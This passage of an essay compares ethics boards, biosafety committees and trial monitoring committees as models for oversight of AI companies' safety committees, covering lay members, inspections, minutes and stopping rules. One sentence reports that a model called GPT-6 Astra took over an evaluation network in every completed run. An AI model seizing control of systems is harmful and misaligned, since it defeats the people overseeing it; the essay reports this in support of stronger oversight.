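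One explanation is that an assigned reviewer has to discuss the whole protocol, including parts she can't judge, while an unassigned member can wait until she has something to say. If so, a company shouldn't ask its general to present an evaluation report to the other directors to involve her more. She might contribute more by questioning someone else's presentation.

Lay members often see their job as narrow. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* surveyed 28 nonscientists on the agency's own boards, and 89 percent replied. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents thought their primary duty was to review the consent document. Some boards have lay members read entire protocols, while others give them little beyond the consent form, though even then their comments have sometimes been very important.

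*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025), the most recent overview, covers 38 studies from around the world. It reports that lay members mostly concentrate on the consent form and rely heavily on the scientists for the rest of the protocol. Some of this deference is reasonable, since the scientists know more. But several of the studies describe doctors and scientists dominating the discussion, so some lay members may defer because of status, much as people in laboratory experiments on group discussion keep quiet about facts that only they know.

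Another study in the review compared nonscientists on ethics boards with members of community advisory boards, which advise researchers on behalf of the people they study. The nonscientists thought they lacked expertise, while the community advisers saw themselves as experts on their community and its experiences. The two groups may have had fairly similar backgrounds, but only the community advisers had a role defined by what they knew. If a company appoints a retired general as its "non-technical" director, it encourages her to think of herself as the nonscientists did. It would do better to tell her and everyone else that she is there to judge who might attack whom, and with what resources.

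Lay members are most likely to improve a board's decisions about consent forms, but the evidence that boards improve these forms is weak. Bradford Gray, Robert Cooke and Arnold Tannenbaum studied reviews at 61 institutions in 1974 and 1975. Boards changed consent forms more than anything else, but the changed forms were, on average, no more readable or complete than the originals. Average scores can miss an important correction, such as a new sentence about a serious risk, and boards may have improved in the fifty years since. The finding still suggests that the number of changes a committee demands is a poor measure of its usefulness.

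In one case, lay members clearly affected decisions. Rowan Chlebowski's year-long study of one teaching hospital's board, published in 1984, lists lay members' concerns about protecting participants among the main reasons for delaying approval. The others were serious problems with the consent form and study designs that seemed unlikely to answer the research question. The summary doesn't show how many delays were due to lay members, or whether the scientists would have raised the same concerns without them.

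The nearest equivalent to a consent form for an AI model is probably the public account of its risks, in which the company tells customers and the public what they are being exposed to. A lay director could compare this account with the internal evaluation report and check whether both would give a reader the same impression of the danger. This would be useful, but somebody else would already have decided how dangerous the model was.

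Scientists on a board may also lack the expertise they need. Only a minority of the studies that Tumilty and colleagues reviewed found boards short of expertise in general, but many reported problems with particular subjects, including data science and other new technologies. Outside experts helped when boards consulted them, though nobody seems to know how often they do. Gray and colleagues also asked whether boards made judgments they weren't qualified to make. Between 21 and 28 percent of board members agreed that this happened at least to some extent, compared with 43 to 49 percent of the researchers whose work they reviewed. The researchers may have agreed more often because they resented the interference, but they also knew their own subjects better.

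Almost all of the 38 studies relied on surveys or interviews, and none can show which mix of members makes the best decisions. Tumilty and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence on this question. A company therefore can't use the IRB research to decide whether to appoint two lay directors or three.

### Inspections, paying clients and the missing measure

The US government has inspected IRBs for decades, but GAO reported in 2023 that neither of the responsible federal agencies had assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people. The agencies check whether boards follow the regulations, and they do few inspections. The FDA averaged 133 a year from 2010 to 2021, and the HHS office aimed for three or four routine ones. At that rate, the two agencies would need about 17 years to visit each of the country's roughly 2,300 boards once.

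Inspectors also look mainly at what is easy to verify. SACHRP notes that inspectors' findings usually concern things like the minutes, whether enough members attended and whether the consent form has all its required parts. Inspectors are unlikely to tell a board that it misjudged the balance of risk and benefit. A board could therefore pass an inspection after many meetings like those Lidz and colleagues recorded, in which nobody discussed that balance.

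More of the work has moved to independent boards, which aren't part of the institutions that conduct or sponsor the research. They reviewed 48 percent of research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012. There are fewer of these boards than before because companies backed partly by private equity have merged many of them. Some policymakers worry that a board that earns money from each review will favour speed over care. Coast advertised its speed, which fits this worry, but the two boards that objected to the fake device were independent too. A university's board also belongs to an institution that wants its researchers to succeed. GAO's figures don't show which kind of board reviews research better.

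Boards have also become harder to compare. Under the older system, which Robert Levine of Yale describes in the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, each site in a study had its own board. Since 2020, HHS has required a single board for most multisite studies that it supports. Researchers no longer have to reconcile competing demands, but they also can't see what a second board would have noticed. An AI company with one safety committee has the same limitation, unless it occasionally pays for a second review.

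GAO suggested several ways to measure effectiveness, including surveys, audits of meetings by members of other boards, and mock protocols. HHS asked SACHRP for advice, and the committee replied in October 2023. It reviewed the existing measures and found that most were proxies for effectiveness. Training shows that members have attended a course, and accreditation shows that a board meets the accreditor's standards. Participants could describe how they were treated in a study, but they rarely know anything about the board that approved it.

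SACHRP also considered judging boards by whether they were reasonable. One sign would be that people who disagree with a decision can still see the argument for it. This standard allows for legitimate differences, but the committee admitted it would be very hard to measure consistently and would reflect the members' own cultural biases. It also warned that any single measure could lead boards to pursue a good score and neglect everything else.

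The most direct measure of how well boards work would be the harm they prevent, but nobody knows what would have happened without them. Research seems to have become safer since the 1970s, but researchers have also become better educated and more open about their work. SACHRP points out that separating the boards' effect from these other changes would take a randomised trial or something like it. Harm to a participant doesn't prove that a board failed, because boards are allowed to approve research with some risk.

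Even if the law allowed such a trial, it would need roughly 94,000 studies, half of them unreviewed. This assumes that one unreviewed study in 1,000 causes a serious, preventable harm, that review halves the rate, and that researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. In October 2022, about 21,000 registered clinical studies were recruiting people in the US, less than a quarter of the number needed.

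An AI company releases too few major models a year to judge its committee by counting disasters. Mock protocols look much more promising because their writers know what flaws they contain. Goldman and Katz had already shown in 1982 that such a test was feasible, and GAO's investigators had shown how revealing it could be, but SACHRP did not include mock protocols in its list of possible standards. It recommended more money for inspections and training in the short term, along with research into better measures.

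### The studies nobody proposes

People who work with IRBs generally think they protect participants. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, between 96 and 99 percent of each group, researchers included, agreed that review had protected participants at least to some extent. This may partly reflect loyalty or politeness, since few researchers would want to tell an interviewer that their participants had no real protection. But researchers, unlike outsiders, also see how they and their colleagues plan a study when they know a board will read it.

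The main argument that IRBs do more good than their decisions suggest is that researchers may drop a dangerous idea, or add a safeguard, before submitting anything. On this view, boards reject very little because they have already discouraged the worst proposals. The hospital board that Chlebowski studied rejected none of the 168 new protocols it saw in a year. It put off a decision on 13, of which nine were later approved and four never came back.

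Critics can read the same record as evidence of leniency, and rejection rates alone can't show whether they're right. Suppose researchers at each of two universities have ideas for 80 harmless studies and 20 harmful ones. Researchers at one university expect a thorough review, while those at the other expect an easy one.

| | Searching review | Easy review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful studies that researchers submit | 2 | 20 |
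| Harmful studies that the board rejects | 1 | 1 |
| Share of all submissions that the board rejects | 1.2% | 1% |
| Harmful studies that go ahead | 1 | 19 |

An inspector who saw only the decisions would think the two boards were about equally strict. To tell which was stricter, she would have to count the ideas that researchers abandoned, but they rarely record those. If interviewed, they might not remember, or might not want to admit that they had considered something unethical. Comparing research before and after IRBs became compulsory doesn't solve the problem, because the scandals that led to the boards also changed what researchers thought was acceptable.

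The fake device is a small example of deterrence. GAO's investigators withdrew from the two stricter boards before any further review because they faced questions they couldn't answer. A real company with a bad product might have done the same, but it might also have gone to Coast. Deterrence is much weaker when an applicant can choose another board.

A company's safety committee reviews finished models, so it has less opportunity to deter bad proposals, but it could still affect how testers work. Testers who know that directors will ask how long each run lasted and which planned tests were not run may run the longer test in the first place. The committee would then find fewer faults in the reports, and someone who counted its objections might conclude that it was no longer useful.

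## Institutional biosafety committees: minutes, surveys and rule changes

The institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which reviews laboratory work on viruses and similar hazards, is probably the closest existing equivalent to an AI company's safety committee. It judges a technical hazard that could spread, and it belongs to the institution that wants the work to go ahead. An IRB is a less close match because it mostly protects people who have agreed to take part in a study, while a virus that escapes from a laboratory can infect people who have never heard of the research.

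Some of the research that IBCs review could also help someone cause harm on purpose. A federal laboratory worker almost certainly carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the US, which killed five people. But IBCs were created to guard against accidents, and most still focus on them. Their record is therefore less useful as evidence about judging misuse, which worries AI companies more than accidents do.

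IBCs can also consult a federal handbook that has no equivalent for AI models. Biologists sort disease-causing microbes into four risk groups and laboratories into four biosafety levels, and the handbook recommends a minimum level for work with some known microbes. An IBC can often start from that recommendation and ask whether the planned experiment calls for a different level.

### One review

A review starts with the researcher's protocol. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired the committee at Virginia Tech, described the next steps in Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). Protocols were 50 to 100 pages long. Adelman and the biosafety staff assessed each one and assigned it to members with relevant expertise. If nobody at the university had experience with a pathogen, he asked someone at another institution.

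Other institutions have added checks. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Institutional Biosafety Committee*, a subgroup there looks for missing information a week before the full committee meets. For minor reviews that don't go to the full committee, UMass Dartmouth makes the assigned reviewer either confirm that she has enough expertise and no conflict of interest or ask the chair to reassign the work. An AI company could easily copy this by having each director state in writing, before a briefing on a virology test, whether she could judge it. The chair would then know in advance if nobody could.

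The committee then assesses the risk itself. In a draft template for minutes, NIH gives the example of a researcher who wants to inject mice with a virus carrying the gene for part of the tetanus toxin. The virus can't reproduce, and the gene works only in cells that make a particular enzyme, so a worker who pricked herself with the needle should not produce the toxin. A sample decision in the template requires level 2 for the injections and the next 72 hours, level 1 for housing the animals afterwards, and extra care with needles. Finally, the members vote to approve the work, approve it on conditions, or wait for more information.

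A lay member could follow this argument and ask what happens if a needle slips, but she would need a specialist to tell her whether the virus can't reproduce. The committee can demand stricter containment instead of banning the experiment or allowing it as proposed, so it can be cautious without stopping the work. An AI company's committee would have the same advantage if it could choose among several stages of release.

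### Committees that rarely met

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, faxed 390 institutional biosafety committees to ask for their minutes, which NIH required them to provide on request. Many universities declined, and some didn't seem to have an active committee.

In *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, Hammond (2007) told a congressional subcommittee that Utah State University had listed at least 48 protocols that its biosafety committee approved before the committee existed. He also said that the company AlphaVax had emailed safety documents to its committee members and then filed a memo recording that the committee had "met and reviewed" the research, although it had not met for more than three years.

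At its meetings between 2001 and 2004, Emory University's biosafety committee heard general presentations from safety staff but reviewed no projects, and its members rarely had questions. An AI company could make the same mistake by giving its directors regular safety briefings, with proper minutes, at which they never judge a finding.

Hammond was campaigning for tighter rules and picked striking cases, so they don't show how common such failures were. He and the ecologist Margaret Race also made a more systematic comparison. In 2006 the Sunshine Project asked every registered committee for three years of minutes, and from the replies it identified 100 institutions with laboratories at level 3 or above. Hammond and Race then looked up federal grants for work that seemed to need such a laboratory and checked whether the minutes recorded a review of each one.

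| Relevant grants that appeared in the minutes | Institutions | Share of the 68 with such grants |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 3% |
| At least half, but not all | 11 | 16% |
| Fewer than half | 28 | 41% |
| None | 27 | 40% |
| No such grants found | 32 | |

Hammond told Congress that he could verify full oversight at only 2 of 100 institutions. That figure is a little unfair because 32 of them had no grants to check, but the result for the other 68 is still poor. The minutes may explain part of it. Only 27 percent of the institutions routinely named the organisms under discussion, so a committee could have reviewed a plague experiment carefully without its minutes showing it. Hammond's figure is therefore better evidence of bad records than of missing reviews. In *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, a talk at Stanford, Race (2008) concluded from survey data from hundreds of institutions that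 the system needed immediate improvement or replacement.

Some committees reviewed a project and still made the wrong decision. According to Hammond, the committee at the University of Wisconsin–Madison approved work at level 3 with complete genetic copies of the Ebola virus. The NIH Guidelines required level 4 because the researchers had not permanently disabled the copies. NIH, which was funding the research, also missed the error because it didn't check how the committee had applied the rule. The committee had a written rule that covered the case, which most AI committees won't have.

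### What the surveys found

A group of researchers surveyed hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Many of the committees that replied were not training their members, and many approved some research without input from the full committee. Both practices violated NIH's requirements. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions reported having no formal process for making sure that relevant experiments reached the committee.

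Undark summarises these surveys without giving response rates, so nearly 30 could be a large or small share. But institutions have little reason to report breaches they didn't commit, and those that ignored the survey may well have been worse. An AI company would have a similar gap if it let a product team decide whether an updated model was different enough to need review.

Lack of staff may explain some of these failures. Johnson and Dobos (2019), in *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, found that 57 percent of institutions had at least one full-time employee supporting the IBC, compared with 85 percent for IRBs and 86 percent for committees on animal research. Most respondents also said that their IBC reviewed biological hazards beyond those NIH required, which added to its workload.

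None of these surveys measured whether committees judged risks correctly, and IBCs, like IRBs, have no validated measure of effectiveness. NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Self-Assessment Tool* (2014) helps institutions check their compliance with the Guidelines rather than their committees' effectiveness.

### Who the outsiders are

In October 2021, a reporter from Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for recent minutes and permission to attend a meeting. Six weeks later, none had sent minutes. Four eventually sent minutes and an invitation, and the reporter observed three meetings.

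Members moved quickly through a wide range of research. One committee debated whether a study needed biosafety level 1 or level 2, and another considered whether a laboratory had suitable safety procedures for a strain of the COVID-19 virus adapted to infect mice. When a laboratory at Columbia University wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, a community member with expertise in clinical research questioned whether it had sufficient procedures to keep the two viruses from mixing.

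This is the kind of question a company would hope to hear from an outside director. It addressed the proposal's main hazard, and the person asking didn't have colleagues who wanted the work approved. But the three committees knew that a reporter was watching, and more secretive committees didn't invite him. The meetings show what an IBC can do when it works, but not how many IBCs work.

The Columbia member was also hardly a layperson. Undark found that community members are often scientists or biosafety experts. Companies that run IBCs for a fee have invited David Gillum, a former president of the main US association of biosafety professionals, to serve as a community member. A Stony Brook University membership list places one non-affiliated member under biochemistry and molecular biology and another under plant biology.

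GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987) surveyed the chairs of all 312 registered committees, and 84 percent replied. Non-affiliated members came mostly from genetic engineering, the background that chairs considered least important for that role. The chairs most wanted someone from public health, but only about a quarter of committees had one.

Most chairs still valued their non-affiliated members. About 70 percent said these members promoted impartial review of colleagues' proposals, and 76 percent would have kept them even if the rules had not required it. Three-quarters disagreed that explaining technical issues to them took too much time. In the public sector, 42 percent of chairs agreed that these members sometimes raised scientific issues that would not otherwise have come up, as did 63 percent in the private sector.

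Chairs have some reason to speak well of their own committees, so these figures may be too favorable. Even so, they suggest that outside members contribute more broadly than lay members of IRBs, who mostly concentrate on the consent form. The most likely explanation is that so many of the outside members were scientists. If so, the survey supports appointing independent specialists but provides little evidence about laypeople.

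It also suggests that one position can't easily serve two purposes. NIH wants non-affiliated members to represent the surrounding community, but a committee with a difficult agenda will prefer someone who already understands the subject. An AI company that wanted both an independent evaluator and a representative of the public would do better to create a separate position for each.

Committees may also lack specialists. When GAO surveyed IBCs, they were about to review more proposals to release engineered organisms outdoors. Forty-five percent of chairs thought it important to have members with a background in ecology, but only one committee had an ecologist.

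### Reviewing one's own institution

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, argues that the whole system has a "built-in conflict of interest" because the institution that will carry out the research is fully responsible for evaluating it. He has served on the Rutgers committee for 20 years and says it functions well, but he wants laws instead of guidelines and an independent agency to enforce them.

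NIH also has a conflict of interest. David Clem, a city councillor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected at a public hearing in 1976 that the same agency would fund, encourage and regulate the research. NIH's Jessica Tucker told Undark that the agency is well placed to oversee research because its mission is to fund it responsibly. But she also said that NIH does not audit the committees, since that isn't really a funder's role. In 2007 Hammond found no case of NIH suspending an institution's funding over a failing IBC.

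Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, thinks institutions have good reasons to keep their committees strong, because a weak one can lead to trouble. Her argument is more convincing for accidents that outsiders will notice and trace back to the laboratory than for near misses that only the laboratory knows about.

Companies that don't depend on NIH money can also withdraw their committees from NIH's register. In November 2006, Hammond complained to NIH about 40 private-sector committees that had refused to release minutes. By September 2007, eight had provided at least some, while 17 had withdrawn from the register and provided none. Of the 20 leading US biotechnology companies he checked, five had registered committees, and two of those released their minutes. Both were in Cambridge, where a local law required them to follow the Guidelines. Two companies are too few to prove much, but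 the contrast suggests that a legal requirement worked better than voluntary compliance. AI companies' safety policies are largely voluntary, and a company that finds its committee inconvenient can usually rewrite the committee's powers.

Paying outsiders to run the committee doesn't remove the conflict. By 2022 three companies together ran more than 1,000 IBCs. One charged about $6,000 a year and paid the members it recruited about $150 a meeting. Critics worry that a company with a reputation for refusing approval would lose clients. Daniel Eisenman of Advarra, another of the three, replied that pay doesn't depend on the committee's decision, and that approving everything would ruin the company's reputation. The pay arrangement protects individual members from temptation, but the company still needs its clients to come back.

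### Boston University's chimeric coronavirus

Boston University had more oversight than most institutions. It voluntarily posted its IBC's minutes online. City regulations also required a separate committee, convened by the Boston Public Health Commission, to approve work in the university's level 3 and level 4 laboratories. Kate Mellouk, who ran the university's research compliance, doubted that the local rules necessarily made anyone safer. A city official said the commission's frequent inspections gave assurance that federal oversight alone could not.

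In October 2022 scientists at the university reported that they had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. The combined virus, or chimera, killed 80 percent of the mice they infected. Omicron killed none, and the original strain killed all. Critics compared the chimera with Omicron and concluded that the scientists had made a virus more dangerous, while the university compared it with the original strain and said they had made one less dangerous. Both sides accepted the mouse results but used different baselines, and people can disagree in the same way about the uplift from an AI model.

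The university's IBC, which included scientists and local residents, had approved the research, and so had the city's commission. Both bodies were reviewing a plan, so they could not know how many mice would die. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that had funded some of the team's work, knew less about the experiment. Emily Erbelding, an official there, told the health news site STAT that neither the team's grant applications nor its progress reports had made clear that it wanted to do this experiment. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to tell the institute, whose money had helped develop the tools it used.

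Both reviews may have been thorough, but neither guaranteed that the funder would hear about the experiment before journalists did. Similarly, an AI company's committee could examine a finding carefully and the government could still learn of it from the news. The company's policy should therefore state who outside the company must be told and when, regardless of which budget paid for the work.

### Public minutes and a new policy

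IBCs must post online the minutes of meetings held since June 2025. NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* explains that the minutes should include the risk assessment, the containment level and the reasons for particular decisions. Members can't hold a meeting by email, which rules out AlphaVax's method. Institutions may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but not the names of members or organisms.

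Readers can now learn that a committee met, who attended and what reasons it recorded. They usually can't learn whether the non-affiliated members spoke, because the minutes don't have to attribute remarks. The minutes also don't include the full protocol, so readers can't easily spot a hazard that nobody raised. The researchers who found gaps in IRB discussions had both the applications and recordings of the meetings. Posted minutes would at least let someone repeat Hammond and Race's comparison with federal grants without waiting months for replies.

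Publicity might also lead institutions to keep better records. After a scandal over unreported infections at Texas A&M University in 2007, Hammond asked other institutions for their accident records. Two Texas universities with long-standing programmes on dangerous microbes produced reports, all dated after the story broke. Hammond suspected that the two universities had not been recording earlier accidents or were keeping the records secret, though there may have been no earlier accidents.

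In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the Guidelines altogether. Most of this table is based on NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (NIH, 2026).

| | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Most laboratory work with human health hazards, including natural disease-causing microbes, toxins and prions |
| Review by one member or a subgroup | Not allowed | Allowed for listed types of lower-risk work |
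| Lowering containment | Always needs NIH's approval | Needs NIH's approval for first requests involving the two most dangerous risk groups; the IBC can decide many other cases |
| Incident reports | Available through freedom of information requests | Posted on the institution's website |
| Non-affiliated members | At least two | At least two |

The draft would let one member approve routine work alone, which would allow some of what the earlier surveys counted as violations. This should leave the full committee more time for difficult proposals, but the member might misjudge which proposals are routine. She could refer any proposal to the full committee and would have to report every approval to it, but the work might start before she reports it.

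The required expertise would depend on the research. An institution with level 3 or 4 laboratories would need a biosafety officer as a voting member. One that studies gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a population, would need someone who can assess ecological risk. An AI company could likewise require a virologist to vote on biological findings and a security specialist to vote on cyber findings, instead of relying on one "technical" director for everything.

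The rule on conflicts of interest is weaker than it looks. Members could not review a project in which they took part or had a financial interest, but they would still count towards the quorum, the minimum number who must attend. NIH lets each institution set that number. On a committee of five with a quorum of three, if only three members attended and two had a conflict, one person would decide. NIH recommends, but doesn't require, that a member not affiliated with the institution be present. The rule also covers only personal interests, while every employee on the committee has some interest in the institution's success.

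The draft's provision on new organisms is the most relevant to AI companies. If an organism is novel and the federal handbook has no risk group or minimum level for it, the local committee could not approve the work until NIH had set the containment level. The draft lists chimeras as an example of novel organisms, so an experiment like Boston University's might need NIH's permission. Local committees would still decide on familiar hazards, but NIH would make the first decision on unfamiliar ones. Most new frontier models would count as unfamiliar. By the same reasoning, a company's own committee could approve minor updates, but an outside body would have to agree before the company released a much more capable model.

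Comments on the draft closed on October 19, 2026. NIH does not appear to have published a final version by early December, and the policy would take effect six months after publication, so the Guidelines still apply.

### A committed chair and enough staff

Defenders of IBCs can point to Virginia Tech. Soon after Adelman joined its committee in 2007, NIH decided that the committee wasn't functioning properly and made it re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Researchers were used to what Adelman called "minimal review, rubber-stamping" and took some time to adapt. He later became chair and came to believe that IBCs can be effective if they have a committed chair and strong support from the university.

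Adelman was judging his own work, but his account is plausible, and he was also willing to criticize the system. He told Undark that he didn't think NIH's hopes for public participation had been fulfilled anywhere. His account also shows how much the committee depended on its chair. He was seeking tenure when he took the role, so he needed the approval of senior colleagues while telling some senior researchers that their protocols weren't good enough. Some of these conversations became confrontational, and a less determined chair might have approved the protocols. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may feel a similar pressure when telling the managers who appointed them that a model isn't ready.

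It also took an order from NIH to start the improvement. A good chair probably could not have made the whole campus submit to a second review on his own authority, and no outside body has the power over most AI companies that NIH had over the campus.

The other part of the defenders' case is about staff. In its response to NIH's plans, ABSA International (2026), the biosafety association that Gillum once led, supported "empowering and professionalizing" the committees and their administrators. Its members would benefit, but the staffing survey suggests that the committees do need this support. Under the draft policy, a biosafety officer would also inspect laboratories regularly to check whether researchers were keeping to the conditions of their approval, which a committee of busy scientists can't do. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be an employee who works for the committee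 and can open the evaluation logs without asking the testers first.

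## Trial monitoring committees and drug advisory panels

Two kinds of medical committee review results, as an AI company's committee does, whereas ethics and biosafety committees mostly review plans. A data monitoring committee reviews results during a clinical trial and advises whether to stop it. An advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually meets after the trials, often to advise whether the agency should approve a drug. Both usually see better evidence than an AI committee does, and later results sometimes show whether their advice was right.

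### A committee that knows more than the company

In a randomised trial, patients are randomly assigned to a group that gets the new treatment or one that doesn't, and often neither they nor their doctors know which group they are in. Somebody still has to check whether one group is dying faster. If the drug's maker did this, its staff might change the trial to suit the early results. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, which discusses a confidential comparison of the two groups in a closed session.

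A data monitoring committee is generally the only group that sees both safety and effectiveness results by treatment while a trial is running, according to the law firm King & Spalding's summary of FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The draft would replace guidance from 2006 but was still not in effect in July 2026. It advises against showing a committee only the safety results, because the committee can't tell whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefit.

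The monitoring committee therefore knows more about the results than the drug company does, which reverses the usual arrangement. An AI company's directors hear about a finding after the staff have decided how to present it, but a drug company that hasn't seen the results can't choose which ones to emphasise. The statistician who prepares the committee's report can still make that choice. Some companies hire an outside statistician for this reason, though often the trial's own statistician does the work. One new committee member, himself a statistician, recalled that the trial's staff "were telling me what I ought to be deciding."

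That interview comes from the DAMOCLES project, the most thorough study of these committees. *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (Grant, Altman and colleagues, 2005) reports the project's literature review, survey of trials and interviews with committee members. Committees usually had three to eight people, and there was general agreement that they should include at least one clinician and one statistician. Among 20 trials then under way that had a committee, none had an ethicist or a consumer representative on it, although one had a nurse to speak for patients.

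Interviewees disagreed about including consumer representatives. Opponents thought laypeople would struggle with the data and read too much into early results, while supporters thought their presence would make the other members feel more accountable. Most of the evidence is about specialists from different fields working together, so we can infer little from it about how well someone outside those fields, such as a retired general, would judge capability findings.

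### One interim analysis

Suppose a trial of a heart drug has enrolled 1,000 of its planned 2,000 patients. Of the 500 on a placebo, 60 have died, and of the 500 on the drug, 40 have died. The death rates are 12 and 8 percent, so the difference is 0.04. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.12 × 0.88/500 + 0.08 × 0.92/500) = 0.019

The difference is therefore about 2.1 standard errors. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 3.5 percent of the time. Many researchers would call that significant, since the usual limit is 5 percent. But the committee will look at the data several times, and each look is another opportunity for a false positive. With five evenly spaced looks, a drug that does nothing would pass the 5 percent test at least once in about 14 percent of trials.

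A stopping boundary deals with this by requiring stronger evidence to stop a trial early. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* describes a common version. The trial tested whether people should restart drugs that prevent clots after a bleeding stroke, and its committee worked on the principle that stopping early might require a difference of at least three standard errors. An ineffective treatment would show a difference that large at any one look about 0.27 percent of the time, so the chance of this happening at least once in five looks is no more than 1.4 percent. In the heart trial, the drug would reach this boundary only if 32 or fewer of the patients taking it had died.

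A committee member with no training in statistics can see that 2.1 is less than 3. More importantly, the trial's designers decided in advance how much evidence is enough, so nobody has to decide that while looking at an exciting result.

Committee members still have to use their judgment in many ways. Some hospitals may be slow to report deaths, the drug may cause bleeding that offsets part of its benefit, or another trial may have recently found the opposite. RESTART's committee also had to consider whether the result would change how doctors treat patients, which no formula can determine.

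Decisions may be hardest when the new treatment seems to be doing harm. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian) counts this among the most complicated and ethically difficult situations in monitoring. Patients could die while a committee waits for harm to reach three standard errors, so a trial can require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. How much less depends partly on values, so a layperson can reasonably help decide.

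Stopping rules can also cover practical failures. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* is the protocol for a bowel cancer trial whose monitoring committee consists of a surgeon, an oncologist and a statistician. The trial ends after the first 80 patients if fewer than half of the experimental group complete the operation, or if major complications are at least 20 percent higher in that group. The steering committee makes the final decision, but it must tell the ethics committee whenever it doesn't follow the monitoring committee's advice. An AI company could similarly promise to tell a government institute whenever it rejects an expert committee's recommendation, even if the institute had no power to enforce it.

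### When the committee and the boundary disagree

In 1998 a committee was monitoring AML12, a British leukaemia trial that compared five courses of chemotherapy with four. *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (Wheatley and Clayton, 2003) reports that patients assigned to the extra course were dying at 0.47 times the rate of the others at the committee's first look and 0.55 times at its second. These looks covered 340 and 480 patients, according to Applied Clinical Trials, and the committee recommended continuing the trial because it didn't believe that one more course could help so much. The benefit had disappeared by the final analysis of 1,078 patients. There were 157 deaths with the extra course and 140 without it (Medical Xpress, 2015).

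The committee had no stopping rule. The two early results had *p*-values of 0.003 and 0.002, or about 3.0 and 3.1 standard errors, so applying the three-standard-error boundary mechanically would have almost stopped the trial at the first look and stopped it at the second. Doctors would then have given later patients a toxic treatment that didn't work. The members avoided this because they knew enough about chemotherapy to find the result implausible, which a lay member could not have done.

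People tell this story because the committee turned out to be right. If the extra course had worked, the committee's scepticism would have led to deaths. Early results do tend to overstate benefits, as the statistician Stuart Pocock warned about trials that stop early for an apparent major benefit. But an AI committee should be careful about adopting the same scepticism. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over AISI's Zero Energy network, but its successor GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 completed runs. A director who dismissed that jump as implausible would have been wrong and would have made a dangerous release more likely. AML12's committee responded to its doubts by collecting more data, and an AI committee can do the same before a release.

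Grant and colleagues describe a committee that overrode its stopping rule for other reasons. The committee, made up of a statistician, a nurse researcher and a representative of the health service's purchasers, was monitoring a trial of gel beds for preventing pressure sores during surgery. At the first look, after 181 patients, the result was beyond the stopping boundary. The members continued the trial anyway, partly because they worried that measuring sores was subjective and thought doctors would want a larger trial. At the second look the result was back inside the boundary. It crossed again at the third, and the trial stopped with 446 patients. The final result agreed with the third look.

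A committee can also be too reluctant to stop. In a trial of steroids for severe infection, the data reached the boundary for concluding that the treatment made no difference to deaths. The monitoring committee wanted to continue because steroids seemed to cut deaths by 75 percent in a subgroup of 51 patients. A second committee pointed out that this apparent benefit rested on only eight deaths, and ended the trial. When the monitoring committee appealed, two anonymous outside reviewers sided with the second committee. Such conflicts seem to be rare. Only one of the 11 North American trial groups that replied to a survey knew of anyone overruling a monitoring committee's decision to stop or change a trial.

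### Four difficult trials

Grant and colleagues also interviewed the members of four committees that had faced hard decisions. In one trial, a treatment for critically ill patients was clearly saving lives, but nobody would know until later how many survivors were severely disabled. The clinicians expected the statisticians to have the answer, and the statisticians said it was a clinical question. One member said he would have liked to hear how somebody outside the study would weigh the two outcomes. The members were experienced specialists with good data, but at least one of them still wanted a layperson's view on a question of values.

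Another committee had two joint chairs, whom a colleague described as providing lay and ethical oversight. The members thought this worked well. They recommended ending the trial because more data were unlikely to show a clear difference between the treatments. The organisers continued the trial for another seven months, and by then an apparent survival advantage had disappeared. Laypeople can evidently lead such a committee, at least when its specialists can explain the data to them.

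The third committee hurriedly held its first meeting by telephone after new evidence arrived from outside the trial. One member thought the call lasted half an hour. The chair and another experienced trialist did most of the talking, although neither knew the medical field. The members who did know it were less certain and found it hard to object. The committee recommended continuing the trial, but the steering committee stopped it. An AI board should also consider whether a confident statistician might silence its virologist, not only whether its lawyer might defer to its machine-learning professor.

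The fourth committee recommended stopping a trial in which a new drug seemed to be killing patients. At least one member of the trial's steering committee wanted to continue, but the sponsoring company then announced it would stop funding the trial. One member of the monitoring committee remembered being the only dissenter, but none of the others interviewed remembered any disagreement. A company that wants to know later what its directors thought should have each of them write down their view at the time.

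The researchers chose these trials because the decisions were difficult, and relied on people's memories of them. Nobody has measured how often such committees decide correctly. *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC* (Snowdon, Elbourne and colleagues, 2015) notes that researchers can seldom study the committees because the interim data are confidential. AI companies' committees will probably be just as hard to study.

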